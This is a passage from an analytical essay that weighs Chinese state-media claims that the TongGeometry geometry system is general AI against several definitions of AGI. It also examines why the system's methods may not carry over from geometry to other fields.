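Yang's headline is easier to defend than the sentence that follows it. The headline places TongGeometry's advance in the "field" (领域) of logical reasoning for general AI, and a system can be part of a general-AI research program without being general itself. Yang also says that the team will keep developing its "Tong series" of general intelligence models, so readers had some reason to see TongGeometry as one part of a larger program.

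TongGeometry resembles BIGAI's wider design in some respects. The institute says that Tongtong combines neural networks with symbolic logic, as TongGeometry does. One of Zhu Songchun's requirements for general AI is that it find its own tasks, or "see what needs to be done", and TongGeometry's search finds problems that nobody has asked about. The system uses the same rule engine to pose and solve problems, and in the journal abstract Zhang and colleagues describe it as "both a mathematical discoverer and a solver".

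Like TongGeometry, BIGAI's theory has a value function, V, which is supposed to help an agent decide which goals are worth having. TongGeometry's value model only estimates how many steps remain to a goal that someone else has chosen.

Zhu Yixin's argument is about the method. People can't label examples of everything a human-level system would need to learn, so a system that produces its own training material by logic is appealing. Trinh and colleagues gave a similar reason for AlphaGeometry's design, which is that translating human proofs into a form machines can check takes too much work in most areas of mathematics.

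This is a good reason to call TongGeometry research toward general AI, but Yang and Xinhua called it a general AI system, which is a claim about what the program can already do.

### Testing it against the definitions

TongGeometry isn't general AI even by the least demanding standard, the People's Daily distinction between general-purpose and specialized AI. It both poses and solves geometry problems, but these two tasks belong to one narrow subject and use the same rules. If two such tasks were enough, a chess program that also composed chess puzzles would be general AI.

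TongGeometry does somewhat better on the Economic Daily's four properties, though it has no universality. It has some creativity, since a contest used one of its problems, and some autonomy, since its search runs without anyone choosing each step. Its language models learned from a fixed collection of generated problems, and Zhang and colleagues don't report that the models keep learning from the problems they solve.

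The usual English definitions are stricter. CSET defines AGI as software that "emulates or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks". Hannas and colleagues quote a definition that puts more weight on learning, requiring the ability "to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can".

TongGeometry cannot try to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because its problem language has no way to state the question. A student who had never heard of primes could learn the definition in a minute and start trying examples. Before TongGeometry could start, programmers would have to write new objects and rules, generate new problems and train new models, so the programmers would do most of the learning.

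These definitions are open to the objection that Hannas and colleagues make to "AGI", that it takes human beings as the measure of all intelligence. Hannas and colleagues offer three definitions that don't mention people, which describe intelligence as achieving goals "in a wide range of environments", as adapting with "insufficient knowledge and resources", and as "efficient cross-domain optimization". TongGeometry doesn't fit these much better, because it works in a single domain, with rules that its programmers supplied in advance.

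TongGeometry also falls short of BIGAI's standards for general AI. In the Peking University forum interview, Zhu Songchun says that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, identify tasks for itself and make decisions based on values. TongGeometry fails the first requirement. It comes closest to meeting the second, but people decided beforehand that it should search for facts whose proofs need an extra construction. People also wrote the scoring rules for contest problems and made the final choices, so the judgment about which problems were good was largely theirs.

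TongTest rates agents on vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. TongGeometry can't process a printed figure or a question in ordinary words, and it can't move anything. TongTest could rate its cognition and learning, but only on geometry.

The objection that *Brain in a Vat* raises against language models also applies to TongGeometry, which has had no more contact with real objects than they have. It represents a point as a letter with a position and some facts attached, and it covers a narrower range of subjects than a language model does.

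Zhang and colleagues claim none of this for their system. In the preprint, they call it "a tree-based system for synthetic Euclidean planar geometry", where "synthetic" means reasoning directly about points, lines and circles instead of using coordinates. Apart from the institute's name and a footnote on the word "Tong", neither the preprint's main text nor the journal abstract mentions general AI. Zhu Songchun told CGTN that most people from companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs who use it "as a term for fundraising, to attract public attention". One could make a similar complaint about state media's use of the term for TongGeometry.

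### Whether the method could work in other fields

Zhu Yixin's claim about a path to AGI would be more persuasive if the method worked well outside geometry. Some of the general idea should apply to other fields, but geometry has unusual advantages.

A program that deduces facts about a geometric figure eventually runs out of new ones. A figure with ten points has at most 45 lines through pairs of them. Those lines form 990 pairs, each with an angle, so there are about 490,000 possible equalities between two of these angles. A computer can work through a list of that size and stop when it finds nothing new. In arithmetic, a program can keep deducing facts forever without reaching an interesting theorem. From "n is even", for example, it can derive that n + 2 is even, then n + 4, and so on.

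A fixed set of rules can also settle more of geometry than of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that can, in principle, decide every statement of elementary geometry, whereas Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could write out will settle every question about whole numbers. TongGeometry's rules are much weaker than Tarski's procedure.

The missing step in a geometry proof is often a midpoint, an intersection or a circle, so a program can choose from a short list of constructions. In other subjects, the missing step can be almost anything. One problem, for example, is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from an eight-by-eight grid. The missing step in the usual proof is to color the grid like a chessboard. Opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30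 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so the dominoes can't cover the grid.

Like the midpoint in the isosceles triangle, the coloring isn't mentioned in the question, and the proof is easy once someone has thought of it. But no short list would contain all the colorings, functions and unchanging quantities that such problems can need, and some problems need a kind of object that nobody has used before.

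Checking a suspected fact also takes little computation in geometry, because a program can test it by measuring random figures, as GeoGen does. Most such facts amount to polynomial equations in the coordinates, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is almost never zero at a random point. Examples are much less reliable in number theory. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

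Each line of a TongGeometry proof applies one rule to a few earlier facts, so a program can check the proof almost instantly. This advantage mostly disappears outside mathematics. No list of rules can confirm every step of a medical diagnosis or a business plan, and a system that trained on its unchecked conclusions would learn its own mistakes.

BIGAI's program for inequalities, AIPS, shows that a similar approach can work in a second subject. But inequalities, like geometry, are an area where a program can choose from known moves. AIPS's developers also built it separately, with different rules, so it and TongGeometry are two specialized programs rather than one general program.

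Covering even one subject by hand takes a lot of work. AlphaGeometry's language could still express only 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 after Chervonyi and colleagues extended it.

A general proof checker such as Lean removes one of these obstacles, because it can check proofs in most areas of mathematics, but it doesn't supply the ideas for them. When ByteDance's team used Lean for subjects other than geometry at the 2025 IMO, a large language model had to write the proofs.

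### General-purpose models

The approach that Zhu Songchun criticizes has produced broader systems than TongGeometry. The Google and OpenAI models that reached the gold-medal level in 2025 handled algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and they did not need a separate list of constructions for each subject.

General-purpose models also write software, translate documents and discuss medicine or law. A user can often get one to do an unfamiliar task by describing it and giving an example or two. People disagree about whether such models are AGI, partly because they define AGI differently, and BIGAI's researchers would say that the models still lack contact with the world. But these models are far closer to AGI than TongGeometry is in breadth and in learning new tasks.

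A general-purpose model could still use a geometry engine to check its proofs, much as InternGeometry does, but the language model would supply most of the generality. TongGeometry also relies on language models to suggest extra points to add to a diagram, so it is a poor example of a route to AGI without language models.
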